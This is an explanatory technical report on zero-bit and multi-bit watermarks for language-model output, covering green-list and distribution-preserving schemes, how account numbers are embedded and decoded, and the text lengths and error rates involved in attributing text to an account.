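# Multi-bit and zero-bit watermarks: when a hidden mark shows which account produced an AI output

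## What a watermark can carry: presence or a message

A watermark for AI output is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into the text, images or sound its model produces, so that a program can find it later. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces watermarking to early thirteenth-century papermakers, who added thin wire patterns to their moulds. The wire left a faint figure in the sheet that identified the mill or the quality of the paper. AI watermarks come in two kinds. A zero-bit watermark carries only its own presence, so the program returns yes or no. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, called the payload, such as a model version, a time or an account number.

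Someone who finds an anonymous paragraph on a public forum might want to know whether a particular company's model wrote it and, if so, which customer asked for it. For many purposes the first answer is enough. A teacher reading an essay, or a company removing machine-made text from its training data, does not need an account number. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a case where the first answer is not enough, in which a scammer runs a chatbot that courts lonely people and persuades them to hand over large sums. The victims will not think to run a detector, and if a messaging platform detects and bans the bot, the scammer just moves to another platform. If the messages could be traced to an account, the model's provider could close it, or the police could investigate.

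A provider could in principle answer both questions by keeping a copy of everything its models produce and searching the copies. Zhao and colleagues list the drawbacks: this takes storage and coordination among companies, it exposes private conversations, and nobody can keep such a record for an open model running on other people's machines. A watermark instead puts the evidence in the output.

### Tokens, sampling and keys

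Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. GPT-4, for example, forms "watermarking" from "water", "mark" and "ing". At each step, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by giving token k, with logit l_k, a probability of exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and starts again.

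A text watermark of the kind discussed here is embedded in that random draw. After "The weather today is", the words "mild", "cold" and "sunny" could all come next, and a provider can influence which one appears without a reader noticing. After "Barack", nearly all the probability is on "Obama", so the provider has almost nothing to influence. Entropy measures this freedom to choose among words, and low-entropy text is hard to watermark with any method. Cohen and colleagues give the extreme case of a request for the text of the Gettysburg Address. Anyone could have copied the correct reply from a book, so a detector that rarely flags innocent text must not flag it.

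The provider also uses a key, a secret value that fixes the pattern. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, though its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Anyone with the key can therefore take a finished text and recompute, token by token, the random choices that would have governed its generation. A detector is a procedure that recomputes these choices and scores how well the text matches them. It typically needs neither the prompt nor the model.

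### The green-list watermark

The best-known text watermark, and the simplest to follow, comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In the version with a secret key, the software does four things before each new token:

1. It computes a pseudorandom seed from the key and the preceding token, or the preceding few.
2. With that seed it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
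3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and samples as usual.

The lists change with every new context, so no word is green throughout a text. A simpler variant forbids red tokens, so "Obama" may become impossible after "Barack". Adding δ instead avoids this. With δ = 2, every green token's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. The effect is strongest where the model has many plausible options and almost disappears where it has only one. If many tokens are equally likely and half of them are green, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 50% to 88%. If a single red token has a probability of 99.9%, it still has at least 99.3% afterwards.

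To test a text, the detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. Write T for the number of tokens and G for the number of green ones. Someone who wrote without the key would hit the green list about γT times by luck, and the detector measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose the forum paragraph has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5, and 130 of the tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24. Under the normal curve, unmarked text scores this high about once in 100,000 times.

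Real marked text usually scores higher. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue about 500 news-like passages for 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, which corresponds to a z of 8.4. The team counted a text as marked when z exceeded 4, which should happen with unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000. Of the continuations, 98.4% passed this threshold. The misses were mostly low-entropy text. In some, the model reproduced a memorized passage, and in another it filled in a template of sports results and time stamps.

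The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that would reach the score, not the probability that a human wrote this particular paragraph. If a platform ran the detector over ten million unmarked posts of 200 tokens, about 110 would score 4.24 or higher. How much weight one positive result deserves depends on how many texts the platform tested and how common marked text was among them.

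The formula can also underestimate false positives. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, ran detectors over 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens under ten different keys. That made a million tests for each setting, where earlier work had used about 500 unmarked samples. False positives were far more common than the z-score predicts. This is partly because the normal curve only approximates the true distribution of G, which is binomial. (For 130 green tokens in 200, the exact probability is 1.3 in 100,000 and the curve gives 1.1, a small error that grows for shorter texts and stricter thresholds.) The rest comes from repetition. Identical preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so a phrase that recurs twenty times gives the same result each time, but the formula counts these as twenty independent results.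 One ordinary passage about a genus of insects, full of repeated line breaks, scored so high that the nominal probability of its score was 10⁻²¹.

Fernandez and colleagues corrected this with two simple changes. They used the exact distribution, and they counted each combination of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested for repeated phrases. The measured false-positive rates then matched the predicted ones, except for a slight excess when the lists did not depend on the preceding tokens. Accurate rates matter a good deal when a positive result identifies a person. Zhao and colleagues define the false-positive rate so that it must hold for any fixed text, with only the key random, because a detector that meets the rate on typical prose might still keep flagging one kind of writing.

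The calculation uses only one key. A detector with a different key computes different lists, finds about half the tokens green, and reports no watermark. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) accordingly defines the zero-bit question as whether a text came from "a given watermark". The detector can detect only its own key's mark, so a negative result doesn't rule out another mark.

### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

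The green list makes certain words more likely in certain places, but many zero-bit marks don't use this kind of bias. A distribution-preserving watermark keeps the model's probabilities as they are and replaces only the random numbers that the software uses to sample from them.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a toy model whose vocabulary has two tokens, 0 and 1. At each step, ordinary software draws a fresh random number u between 0 and 1, and outputs token 0 if u is no greater than the model's probability for 0. The watermarked version follows the same rule but takes u from a secret list that the provider shares with the detector. The numbers on the list are uniformly random, so a token with a probability of 70% still appears 70% of the time. But the output now lines up with the list, because small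 numbers produce 0 and large ones produce 1.

The detector adds up the distance between each token and its number on the list. For text unrelated to the list, the distance averages 0.5 per token. For marked text, it averages 0.25 when the model finds both tokens equally likely and 0.29 when one of them has a probability of 70%. When the model is certain of the token, the average returns to 0.5 and the mark can't be detected. These schemes therefore fail on predictable text for the same reason the green list does. Unlike the green list, they don't bias the output, so someone without the list who counted the 0s and 1s in a single output would see no difference from what the unmarked model produces.

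For a full vocabulary, the usual method is one the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r_v between 0 and 1 for every token v, then picks the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v. Over random keys, it picks each token v with probability exactly p_v. The detector sums −ln(1 − r) over the tokens in the text, and this sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. *TextSeal* (2026) describes the same mechanism, and *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) places one configuration of Google's SynthID-Text in the same family.

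Fernandez and colleagues compared the two approaches on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 20.5 points without a watermark, 20.5 with Aaronson's method and 19.1 with a green list, where the preceding token alone set the pattern. At 30 billion parameters, the averages were 32.6, 32.7 and 32.2. The green list does reduce quality, but only slightly, and in this comparison it lowered the larger model's score by less.

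Papers differ on how much "distribution-preserving" guarantees. The guarantee covers one draw, or one output, averaged over keys, but not a collection of outputs made with the same key. In the toy model, the same prompt and the same list always give the same text, so each copy is a fair sample on its own, but comparing two reveals the watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by starting each output at a random point in a long list, which makes the detector's search slower. Aaronson's method has a related weakness, since a recurring phrase recreates the same random numbers and so the same next word. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore refuse to call it distortion-free, and report that it visibly repeats itself on prompts such as a request for a list of twenty films. *TextSeal* makes the narrower claim that the choice of a single token is distortion-free.

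Undetectability is a much stronger property. It means that no efficient test can tell watermarked output from unmarked output without the key, even if the tester chooses the prompts and collects many outputs. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that every undetectable scheme preserves the output distribution, but not every scheme that preserves the distribution is undetectable. It classifies the green list, Aaronson's method and the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues as detectable. The difference hardly matters to someone who has one paragraph, but it may matter to someone who has collected a thousand from the same account.

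### The two kinds, defined

Nothing so far has put a message into the text. Cohen and colleagues give definitions that show how little changes on paper when one does. Their zero-bit scheme consists of three algorithms:

- KeyGen(1^λ) → sk takes a security parameter λ, which sets how hard the scheme is to break, and returns a secret key sk.
- Wat_sk(Q) → T takes a prompt Q and returns a marked text T.
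- Detect_sk(T) → b takes any text and returns a single bit b, which is 1 for "marked" and 0 for "unmarked".

An L-bit scheme keeps KeyGen and changes the other two algorithms. The generator becomes Wat_sk(m, Q), which takes an L-bit message m as an additional input. Extract_sk(T) replaces Detect and returns a string of L symbols, each of them 0, 1 or ⊥. A ⊥ means the algorithm could not read a bit at that position, and for unmarked text all L symbols should be ⊥. The definition does not specify how to embed the message in the text, and there are several ways to do it.

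The term "zero-bit" is confusing because the detector does output a bit, but the zero refers to the length of the message. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) count the detector's possible results in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*. A message of N bits can take 2^N values, so a detector that must also be able to report "no watermark" has 2^N + 1 possible results. For N = 0, that makes 2⁰ + 1 = 2 results, meaning the mark is either present or absent. Since the provider could have sent only one message, it carries no information beyond the mark's presence.

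A one-bit scheme, by the same count, has three possible results. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) builds one whose detector returns 0, 1 or ⊥, and calls it "single-bit". Other papers use "single-bit" for what this report calls a zero-bit mark, so readers can tell which is meant by checking how many results the detector can return.

Any one-bit scheme can serve as a zero-bit one. The provider always embeds the message 1, and the detector reports "marked" if Extract returns 1 and "unmarked" otherwise. A longer message also works, provided that it never varies. In *Advancing Beyond Identification*, Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023) describe the green list as a multi-bit watermark in which every text carries the same one-bit message. The two kinds thus differ less in their machinery than in whether the provider varies what it embeds. Building a multi-bit scheme from zero-bit marks is harder, since the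 provider must combine several of them to encode a message.

A zero-bit detector can miss a mark that is there or report one that is not. A decoder that reads a payload can make both errors, and it can also read the wrong message from a genuine mark. If the message is an account number, the misreading implicates a customer who had nothing to do with the text, even though the evidence that the model produced it is sound. A low false-positive rate on human writing does not prevent this error, because the text really is marked.

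### Who reads the mark

How much someone can learn from the forum paragraph depends on the tools and records they have, as well as on what the mark carries. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) distinguishes between internal and external observers. An internal observer can run the detectors and has the key mapping, the record of which key or payload belongs to which account. An external observer has neither, and tries to learn what each account's marked text looks like by studying outputs of known origin, such as posts that people have published under their own account names. Neither observer alters the texts or influences how the model generates them.

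An observer is internal if it has access to the detectors and the mapping, whether or not it works for the provider. The provider is normally an internal observer, but so is a platform that has received both, or a public authority that obtained them for one investigation and kept them. A provider that logs every request may already know all this, but Aremu and colleagues respond that logs stay with the provider and cover only its own service, whereas a watermark remains in the text wherever it goes, and anyone with the right access can read it. If the same keys or payloads stay in use, repeated reading turns attribution (naming the account behind one output) into monitoring (a record of what the account has published over time).

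According to Aremu and colleagues, a payload lets an internal observer attribute a text immediately, because the decoder returns a number and the mapping turns it into an account. With a zero-bit mark, attribution depends on how the provider assigns its keys. If all accounts share one key, the detector applies the same test to every customer's text, and a positive result doesn't identify the account. If each account has its own key, the observer can try each key to see which one fits, even though the text contains no account number.

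A multi-bit watermark can give the account number immediately, but this helps little if a 200-token paragraph is too short to hold the number or if the decoded number is often wrong. With a zero-bit watermark, the detector has to try each account's key in turn, which may work for sixteen accounts but not for a hundred million. At that scale, even a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per key would leave about a thousand innocent accounts matching the same paragraph.

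## How a multi-bit watermark writes and returns an account number

Suppose the company behind the forum paragraph has 16 customers and numbers them from 0 to 15. Four bits can represent any of these numbers, and account 11 becomes 1011. In the process Yoo and colleagues describe, the customer sends a prompt, and the company, which knows the customer from the login, generates a reply with the number embedded in it. The customer publishes the text, perhaps after some editing. If someone later reports it as harmful, the company checks whether the text carries the mark and decodes the message. The decoder returns 1011, and the company looks this number up in the key mapping.

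The provider needs to decode a text only once because the text contains the account number. The provider uses the same key for everybody, and the decoder doesn't need a list of customers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible accounts, so 20 bits cover about a million, 27 bits 134 million and 32 bits 4.3 billion. A company that grows from 16 accounts to a million has to fit 16 more bits into every text, but it still decodes a suspicious paragraph only once. Usernames take more bits than serial numbers, and Yoo and colleagues estimate that a username of just five characters needs 35. A username identifies its owner without a table, which is an advantage for the provider but a disadvantage for the customer.

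The work involved in one decoding, and the way it goes wrong, depend on how the software embeds the bits.

### Letting the message choose the green list

To make the green list carry a message, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Codable Watermarking for Injecting Multi-bits Information to LLMs*, add the message to the inputs that determine the split of the vocabulary. With 16 accounts there are then 16 different green lists after every context, and the software favours the one that belongs to 1011. The decoder doesn't know the number, so it scores the text under all 16 and returns the message with the highest score:

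m = argmax over m′ of Σ log P_w(t_l | m′, t_1 … t_(l−1))

Here t_l is the l-th token of the text, and the function P_w gives higher values to tokens on the green list of message m′ than to other tokens. Since all the lists are about the same size, the rule amounts to counting green tokens for each candidate message.

If the paragraph has 200 tokens and 65% of them are on the green list for 1011, the decoder counts 130 matches for that number. The other 15 lists are unrelated to the text, so each matches about 100 tokens by chance, and the highest of their 15 counts is typically about 112. Under these assumptions, the decoder picks the right number about 99% of the time.

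Exhaustive search slows down quickly because the number of candidates doubles with every bit. Fernandez and colleagues use a variant, also described in the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), in which the software draws one list of random numbers for each context and rotates it by m places to embed message m. The decoder still has to score every rotation. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts the time to extract a 32-bit message at about 8 hours for this variant and 8,300 seconds (about 2.3 hours) for the method of Wang and colleagues. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the variant would need 1.85 billion seconds, or almost 59 years, at 48 bits. It may be possible to keep the exhaustive search and make each comparison faster. *Look It Up* (2026) prepares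 a codebook with one short bit string for each possible identity, then finds the entry nearest to the string it extracts from the text. With 24-bit identities, the codebook has 16.8 million entries, but measuring the distance to each one takes very little computation.

A random split can also leave all the sensible next words off the green list. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a second method, Balance-Marking, which uses GPT-2, a small public model, to estimate how likely each next token is, given the last ten tokens. The software shuffles the vocabulary with a seed that depends on the message and the context, then takes tokens from the top of the shuffled list until their probabilities add up to at least half. These tokens form the green list, so there are plausible words to choose from for every account. If GPT-2 gives "Obama" nearly all the probability after "Barack", then "Obama"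 is green for every account and doesn't affect the comparison between them. The decoder has to run GPT-2 as well, but not the provider's own model. *PURA* (2026) also requires the decoder to run a model. This verifier model is used to estimate the entropy at each token, from which the decoder works out how many bits the token carries. The decoder then corrects the result using parity bits, which are redundant bits added for checking.

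### Giving each token one bit to carry

Yoo and colleagues avoid the exhaustive search by splitting up the message instead of embedding it whole. Before each new token, their software does the following:

1. It computes a pseudorandom seed from the preceding tokens, as the green-list method does.
2. It uses the seed to pick one position in the message, say the second of the four.
3. It reads the bit at that position, which for account 1011 is 0.
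4. It uses the seed again to split the vocabulary into two lists, one for 0 and one for 1, and adds δ to the logits of the list for 0.

The decoder repeats the first two steps for every token in the finished text, recomputes the two lists, and notes which of them the token is on. It keeps a separate tally for each position, and the larger count gives the bit. For the 200-token paragraph, the tallies might look like this:

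| Position in the message | Tokens on the list for 0 | Tokens on the list for 1 | Decoded bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 33 | 1 |
| 2 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 31 | 1 |

Each bit gets about 50 tokens. If the overall share is 65%, 32 or 33 of them should be on the favoured side. The standard deviation is 3.4 tokens, so a majority vote gives the wrong bit by chance about 1.3% of the time. The probability that all four bits are right is 0.987⁴, or about 95%. The exhaustive search, which uses all 200 tokens to judge the whole number at once, is right 99% of the time. But for a 32-bit number it would need 4.3 billion scores, while voting on each bit needs only 32 tallies.

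The two methods also fail differently. When the whole message goes into the seed, the green lists for 1011 and 1010 are no more alike than those for 1011 and 0100, so a failed decoding returns an arbitrary number. Yoo and colleagues describe this as all-or-nothing behaviour. With one bit per token, a failed decoding usually gets a single bit wrong, returning 1010 or 1111 instead of 1011. Either error can point to the wrong customer, but the second preserves most of the message. Since a close tally marks a doubtful bit, the decoder can also return several candidate messages in order of confidence. Yoo and colleagues suggest this for investigators who want to narrow down the source of a leak before looking more closely. If the messages are account numbers, most of the accounts on that list will not have produced the text.

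A token can carry more than one bit if the software splits the vocabulary into more than two lists. With four "coloured" lists, each token stands for one of four values, or two bits, so an 8-bit message has only four positions to fill. The software then favours a quarter of the vocabulary at each step instead of half.

### Sharing out the tokens and correcting errors

Real text doesn't spread tokens across the bits as evenly as the example, which assumed about 50 for each. If the preceding token alone determines which bit a token encodes, every token that follows "the" encodes the same bit. Qu and colleagues found that "the" makes up 3.4% of a large collection of web text, which is already more than the 1/32 (about 3.1%) that each bit of a 32-bit message should get. Other preceding words map to that bit too, while some bits get very few tokens. In their illustration, the bits of a 16-bit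 message share 200 tokens, and the counts range from 23 down to 3. If each token has a 65% chance of indicating the correct bit value, a majority vote of three tokens is wrong 28% of the time.

Qu and colleagues therefore group the bits into segments. If each segment in their illustration has four bits, the segments get 48, 56, 48 and 48 tokens. Each token stands for the value of a whole segment, a number from 0 to 15. The software puts this value into the seed, as Wang and colleagues do with the whole message. This keeps the green list at half the vocabulary, whereas splitting the vocabulary into 16 lists would leave the model too few words to choose from.

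In the paper's example, the model is continuing the phrase "Matt sat on the", and the 8-bit message 01100011 is split into four two-bit segments with the values 1, 2, 0 and 3. The last word, "the", selects the second segment, whose value is 2. The software hashes "the" together with 2 to get the green list, which contains "floor" and "couch". The model's logits are 2.2 for "chair", 1.7 for "couch" and 1.0 for "floor", so without the watermark it would write "chair". Adding a bonus of 2 to the green-list words raises "couch" to 3.7, so the model writes "couch" instead.

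The decoder tries every value for each segment and keeps the one with the most green tokens. For b bits in k segments, it computes k·2^(b/k) scores, so a 32-bit message in four segments of eight bits needs 4 × 256 = 1,024. Fewer, longer segments would improve accuracy but require more computation. Qu and colleagues extracted 32 bits in 0.6 seconds.

They add two refinements. The first balances the shares further. The software shuffles the vocabulary with the key and cuts the shuffled list into one group per segment, and an optimization routine places the cuts so that each group's words have about the same total frequency. The routine has to run only once. The second refinement is a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code that also protects data on storage devices. It encodes the message's k segments as n segments, and the decoder can recover the message if at most ⌊(n − k)/2⌋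 of them are wrong. If a provider encodes four segments as six, for example, the decoder can correct any one of them. The code suits this method because a misread segment may contain several wrong bits, and a Reed–Solomon code treats them as one error. But six segments have to share the same 200 tokens, which leaves about 33 for each instead of 50.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

Jiang and colleagues keep Yoo's allocation of tokens to positions but replace the step of adding δ to some logits with a rule that preserves the average probabilities. Their software uses the key and the context to shuffle the vocabulary, then lays the tokens out along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. The red list is the first half of the shuffled tokens if the bit to embed is 0, and the second half if it is 1. The software then sets the probability of the red stretch to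 zero and doubles the probability of the stretch that mirrors it at the other end of the line.

Suppose the candidates after "The weather today is" come in the shuffled order "mild" (40%), "cold" (10%), "sunny" (30%) and "wet" (20%). To embed a 0, the software drops "mild" and "cold" to zero and raises "sunny" and "wet" to 60% and 40%. The reverse order is just as likely, and with that order the software would drop "sunny" and "wet" to zero and raise "mild" and "cold" to 80% and 20%. Averaged over the two orders, every word keeps its original probability. If the two halves don't each add up to 50%, the probabilities in a stretch in the middle stay the same.

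For each position, the decoder counts how many tokens fall on each value's red list. It reverses the usual rule and returns the value with the fewest, because the software avoided the tokens on that value's red list.

This guarantee depends on averaging over shuffles, but the same context always produces the same shuffle. If a context recurs within a reply, the software samples from the model's ordinary probabilities. To vary the message between replies, Jiang and colleagues put the fastest-changing part of a timestamp, such as the seconds or milliseconds, into the first few tokens, so that a repeated prompt doesn't keep getting a reply with the same bias. But an account number never changes, so wherever a context leads to a position that holds part of it, the software applies the same weights in every text from that account, even if the message also contains a timestamp.

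### Using every token for every bit

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* uses each token to encode every bit of the message, instead of assigning each token to one position. For each context, the software randomly splits the vocabulary in two, separately for each bit. With a four-bit message, every candidate token therefore has a random four-bit label, such as 1001 for "mild" and 1011 for "cold". If the account number is 1011, the label for "mild" matches it in three places and the label for "cold" matches it in all four. In the simplest version, the software adds δ to a token's logit for each match, so "cold" gets the larger increase. The number of matches per token follows a binomial distribution across the vocabulary, which gives the method its name. To decode the message, the software recomputes the label of each token in the text, counts each digit as a vote for the bit at that position,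 and takes the majority at each position.

Each bit of the account number now gets 200 votes instead of 50, but the votes are weaker because a single token can seldom satisfy every bit. In the 16-account example, this method works as well when about 58% of tokens agree with each bit as allocating one bit to each token does when 65% agree. The paper proves that spreading every bit over every token never has less statistical power than allocation, but not that it is strictly better in general. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered 32-bit and 64-bit messages more often than earlier methods did.

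An optional addition, the stateful encoder, keeps track of the votes during generation. If the third bit has a comfortable lead and the fourth is behind, another vote for the third adds little, so the encoder favours tokens that help the fourth. It estimates the value of a vote from the chance that the bit will still be read correctly if all remaining tokens vote at random. Because the text's final length isn't known in advance, the encoder averages this estimate over lengths from 200 to 2,000 tokens. Using the stateful encoder makes the whole message more likely to be right but the individual bits less certain, because it stops adding votes to bits that already have a majority.

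An investigator may need to know how certain each bit is. In text without the mark, the votes for each bit should split about evenly, so a standard binomial test can show how likely chance is to produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If 120 of 200 votes are for 1, for example, that probability is less than 1%. The provider can then accept the bits that pass the test and leave the others undecided. Accepting three of the four bits would narrow the 16 accounts down to two.

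### From a decoded number to an account

A decoder that takes the majority or the best score always returns a number, even for text that a person wrote. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* criticizes most earlier work for measuring accuracy only on text known to be marked. In practice most text is unmarked, and if all 16 four-bit numbers belong to customers, such a decoder would wrongly attribute every unmarked paragraph to one of them. The provider must therefore establish that the mark is present before relying on the number.

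It can use the same tallies for this, but it has to allow for the decoder choosing the larger side at each position. In unmarked text, the 50 tokens at a position split roughly 25 to 25, and the larger side averages about 28. Over four positions, about 111 of 200 tokens will seem to support the decoded number, although nobody embedded one. The 130 tokens in the example are still well above 111, but the margin is smaller than it would be over the 100 expected from an even split. Wang and colleagues instead convert the scores into a probability for each possible message and treat the text as human-written unless one message gets at least 99.999%. In their tests, no human-written text passed this threshold, but some marked text also failed it.

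Leaving most numbers unused further reduces the risk of naming the wrong account. If a provider assigns a million accounts random 32-bit numbers, only about one number in 4,300 is in use, so a random misreading will most likely match no account. An error-detecting code catches misreadings more systematically. With k extra check bits, a wrong message goes undetected with a probability of about 2^(−k), but those k bits can't be used for the account number.

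The look-up can accept an inexact match. *CLaW* (2026), a watermark for generated images, compares the decoded bits with every registered user's payload and selects the user with the most matching bits. It accepts the result only if the number of matching bits reaches a threshold set to keep false attributions rare. Such a threshold would be useless with 16 accounts and four bits, because every possible result would match some account exactly. The search grows with the number of users, but it compares short bit strings and needs to decode the image only once.

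Even when the decoder works perfectly, a look-up can point to the wrong person if the service's mapping of marks to users is wrong or someone else was logged in to the account. *TRACEMARK* (2026), which marks images that users edit through an online service, assumes that the service assigned the right mark to the right user. It tested registries of up to 500 users and presents its result as a link from an image in circulation back to the service's request records.

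### Payloads that lead to an account and payloads that don't

All these methods embed bits, which can represent any kind of information. Yoo and colleagues suggest embedding an ID, a timestamp or a location. A multi-bit mark threatens a writer's anonymity only if the payload can be traced to an account, either directly or through a record someone has kept.

Some payloads identify only the tool. *CodeIP* (2024) marks computer code with the ID of the company that supplied the model, which is the same for all of that company's customers. A model version or licence also reveals little about who the customer is, unless very few customers have it. Wang and colleagues propose an open protocol in which many companies would embed their models' names with one public method. Anyone could then run the decoder, which would need only GPT-2, to find out which model wrote a text, but not who had asked for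 it. They also suggest that models could add to the message as a text passes from one to the next for drafting, translation and polishing. The message still wouldn't name an account, though a rare sequence of tools might narrow down the possible writers.

A payload can also encode information about the text itself. Bai wants to stop people from presenting a model's genuine answer as its reply to a question it never received, such as passing off advice on searing a steak as the reply to someone whose pet has died. An ordinary watermark makes this forgery more convincing, because the detector correctly reports that the model wrote the words. In Bai's scheme, the software computes a hash of the prompt, a short string of bits that changes if the prompt does, and embeds it in the first part of the reply. It then embeds a hash of each part in the next. Someone who has the supposed prompt can recompute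 the hashes and compare them with the embedded ones. A false prompt won't match the first embedded hash, and later edits to the reply cause a mismatch where they occur. The scheme doesn't use account information, so two customers who send the same prompt get the same first hash.

These distinctions hold only as long as nobody can connect the payload with other records. If a timestamp is accurate to the millisecond and the provider logs requests, it may match a single entry. The provider could also hash every logged prompt and look for the one that fits Bai's first hash. In both cases the log serves as the key mapping, although nobody set it up for that purpose.

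An account number loses much of its meaning if the provider deletes the table that matches numbers to customers. The number can still expose a customer, though, because anyone who can run the decoder can tell that two texts with the same number came from the same account. If the customer has published one of them under a real name, the other can be linked to that name too.

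## How much text an account number needs and how often it comes out wrong

Reading a message takes more text than detecting a mark, because the tokens are divided among the message's bits instead of all counting toward one yes-or-no answer. Numbering N accounts takes log₂ N bits, rounded up, so 180 million accounts need 28 bits. The 200-token paragraph that gave each of four bits 50 votes would give each of 28 bits only about seven.

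### The arithmetic for 180 million accounts

The following figures are idealised calculations. They assume, as before, that 65% of tokens are on the favoured list, that the tokens are spread evenly over the bits, and that the decoder decides each bit by majority vote, without error correction.

With seven votes per bit, a bit comes out wrong if four or more tokens land on the wrong list, which happens 20% of the time. The account number is right only if all 28 bits are, which happens about 0.2% of the time (0.8²⁸ ≈ 0.002).

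| Accounts | Bits | Tokens per bit in a 200-token text | Chance that a bit is wrong | Chance that the whole number is right | Tokens for a 95% chance of the right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 50 | 1.3% | 95% | 200 |
| 1 million | 20 | 10 | 17% | 2% | 1,600 |
| 180 million | 28 | 7 | 20% | 0.2% | 2,400 |

The last column follows from the same rule. For a 95% chance that all 28 bits are right, each must be right 99.8% of the time. That takes about 85 tokens per bit, or 2,400 in all, roughly 1,800 English words. Detecting one known key with a 1% false-positive rate takes only 170 tokens, about a fourteenth as many. At that length, unmarked text averages 85 tokens on the green list and reaches 100 only about 1% of the time, while marked text averages 110 and reaches 100 about 95% of the time.

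A decoder that scores the whole text under each of the 180 million numbers narrows the gap, needing about 600 tokens on the same assumptions. In information theory, a yes-or-no signal that is right with probability p carries at most 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. For p = 0.65 that is 0.066 bits per token, so no code can reliably send 28 bits in fewer than about 425 tokens.

The quickest way to reduce the amount of text needed is to make the software favour the listed tokens more strongly. If 94% of tokens landed on the favoured list instead of 65%, a bit decided by seven votes would be wrong only 0.04% of the time, and all 28 bits would be right in 99% of 200-token texts. Much of the disagreement between published results comes from differences in how strongly the software favours those tokens.

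Jiang and colleagues derived a lower bound on text length for their own method, which preserves the model's average probabilities and so can't strengthen the mark by distorting them. They required that false positives and missed marks both stay at 1%, and they assumed ideal text in which every word is equally likely and no context repeats. Under those conditions, detecting a mark takes at least about 30 tokens with a one-bit message and about 42 with a two-bit message. The two-bit message needs fewer tokens per bit, but on real text the team detected two bits in 100 tokens less often than one bit in 50. Repetitive text must also be much longer, because the method doesn't mark repeated contexts.

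### What decoders recover from unedited text

Experimenters measure success by bit accuracy and match rate. Bit accuracy is the share of bits the decoder gets right, and a decoder that guesses scores 50%. The match rate, which matters more for account numbers, is the share of texts from which the decoder recovers every bit correctly.

Qu and colleagues compared five methods on 200-token texts from LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, with δ = 6. *Look It Up*, from November 2026, tested its codebook in the same setting. The table gives the match rates in per cent, and a dash means decoding would have taken too long.

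| Method | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | 73.6 | 49.2 | 30.4 | 8.4 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 88.8 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 27.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.4 | 97.2 | – |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.0 | – |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.0 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| *Look It Up*, by edit distance | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | – |

At 20 bits, Yoo's method got 90.8% of the bits right but the whole number right in only 49.2% of texts. If the errors were independent, this match rate would have been about 15%, so they must cluster, with several in some texts and none in others. More error correction doesn't always help. When Qu and colleagues encoded the four segments of a 20-bit message as eight instead of six, the decoder could repair two wrong segments instead of one, but the match rate fell from 97.6% to 95.6% because each segment had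 fewer tokens.

These high rates depend on a very large boost to the favoured tokens. A δ of 6 multiplies each one's weight by about 400, compared with 7.4 for a δ of 2. The software in these tests also always chose the top-scoring token rather than sampling at random. Under those conditions, the mark seemed to do little harm to quality, as 25 people rated marked and unmarked texts almost equally, at 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5. But Jiang and colleagues tested the same method with ordinary random sampling and measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. With 24 bits in 200 tokens, median perplexity rose from 8.0 without a mark to 42.6. With random sampling, a 400-fold boost can bring in words the model would otherwise hardly ever use. Jiang and colleagues' own method kept perplexity at 7.1, but only 87.5% of its bits were right, rising to 92% in 300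 tokens.

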